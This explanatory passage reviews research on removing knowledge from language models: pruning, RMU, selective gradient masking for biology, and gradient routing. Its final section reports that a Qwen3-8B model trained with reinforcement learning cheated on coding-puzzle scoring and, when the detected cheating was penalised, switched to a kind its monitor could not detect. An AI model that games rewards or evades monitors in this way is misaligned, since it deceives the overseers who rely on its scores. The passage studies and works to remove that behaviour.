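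Pruning reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent. After further training on retained data, its accuracy was 41.7 per cent, whereas a model edited with RMU recovered from 47.9 to 55.2 per cent. Pruning also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent. After correction for guessing, the model lost 46 per cent of its measurable cybersecurity knowledge and 22 per cent of its general knowledge. Further training did not restore the lost cybersecurity knowledge in this test, but pruning had left more than half of the original knowledge in place.

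The paper always sets the selected weights to zero. Its argument about silent channels applies equally to halved weights, so training on retained text would leave them halved. If the training data also includes forgotten examples, a halved weight has to move only half as far as a zeroed one to regain its original value. Halving the same 24 million weights would show how much this difference matters, but the paper does not include that experiment.

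### Skills that share neurons

Pruned models may relearn quickly partly because skills don't occupy separate neurons. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in small networks trained to detect whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string was odd. Each network learned two such tasks on separate positions. The researchers then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first task, hoping to remove the second.

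A short period of training often restored part of the network's ability to do the second task. That was too little training to learn such a task from scratch, so some of the machinery for it must have survived. The result depended heavily on the network's random initialization. In some networks, the tasks were separate enough for pruning to remove the second one permanently.

They got a cleaner removal by continuing to train on the first task with a penalty added to the loss:

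$$\lambda\sum_g \lVert\theta_g\rVert$$

where $\theta_g$ contains all the weights of neuron g. The slope of ‖θ‖ has size 1 however small the weights are, so the penalty keeps pulling until a neuron that the first task doesn't need reaches zero. (A penalty on the square of the norm would pull less and less as the weights shrank.) This amounts to gradual down-scaling that ends in hard pruning, with the network adjusting along the way. After it, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the second task at any level of pruning.

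In one experiment, researchers pruned neurons from Llama-3.2-1B while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. After further training on Python, removing the neurons with the lowest weight-times-gradient scores worked no better than removing random ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, at least none that this score can find. The further training may also have hidden a real difference between the two methods. They did not test whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities, so the experiment shows only how easily the Python ability survives pruning.

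### Training a part that can be cut out

If skills don't separate by themselves, a developer can try to separate them during training. Gradient routing does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons for biology.

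| Text | State of the biology part | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Biology part only |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

After training, the method permanently sets the biology part to zero. The rest of the network has already been trained with the biology part at zero, so removing it doesn't give later layers an unfamiliar input.

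Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model predicted biology text worse than both filtered models, as intended. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. On general topics, it did slightly worse than a model trained normally on all the data, by an amount equivalent to about 5 per cent of the training compute.

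Masking can beat filtering because the labels are imperfect. Articles in other categories contain some biology, and a filtered model learns it with all its weights. In the masked model, the biology part already handles such text and so receives most of the update, even without a label. To measure how much is still learned outside the target part, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After they removed the Spanish part, the remaining network was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

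In this experiment, masking did more harm to the retained ability, English. With 1 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the masked model's English was about as good as a filtered model's after 80 per cent of its training.

They then measured how much biology text, mixed with other text, each of the biology models needed to return to the level of a model trained on everything.

| Model | Biology text needed, in tokens |
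|---|---|
| Trained normally, then edited with RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

The masked model needed seven times as much retraining as the one edited with RMU. It took 92 million tokens, equal to about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training data. RMU is easy to reverse, so it is more impressive that the masked model relearned no faster than models that had never trained on the biology articles. Part of this resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this by starting from less-trained filtered models, its relearning curve ended up level with the weak filter's.

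These models are tiny by current standards, and the tests measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer a dangerous question. A developer also has to choose the target before training begins, so the method can't remove unwanted knowledge discovered in a finished model.

A later variant does start from a finished model. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can teach it to cheat on the scoring. They froze the original weights and added two groups of new neurons to every feed-forward block. Examples in which a monitor detected cheating could change only one group, while other examples could change both. After training, they set the group that had absorbed the cheating to zero.

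They tested this on Qwen3-8B with number puzzles to be solved in code, using a monitor that could detect only one of three ways to cheat. Before the cut, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of its answers. Afterwards it almost never cheated, and its success rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than that of the model they had started from. Penalising the cheating that the monitor detected worked less well, because the model switched to a kind that the monitor could not detect and used it about 26 per cent of the time.

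A control model had the same added neurons and the same cut, but every training example could change both groups. It still cheated in about 22 per cent of its answers. Zeroing worked only because training had first gathered the behaviour in one place. Training can gather only what the model learns after the new neurons are added, so anything the original model could already do remains in its frozen weights.
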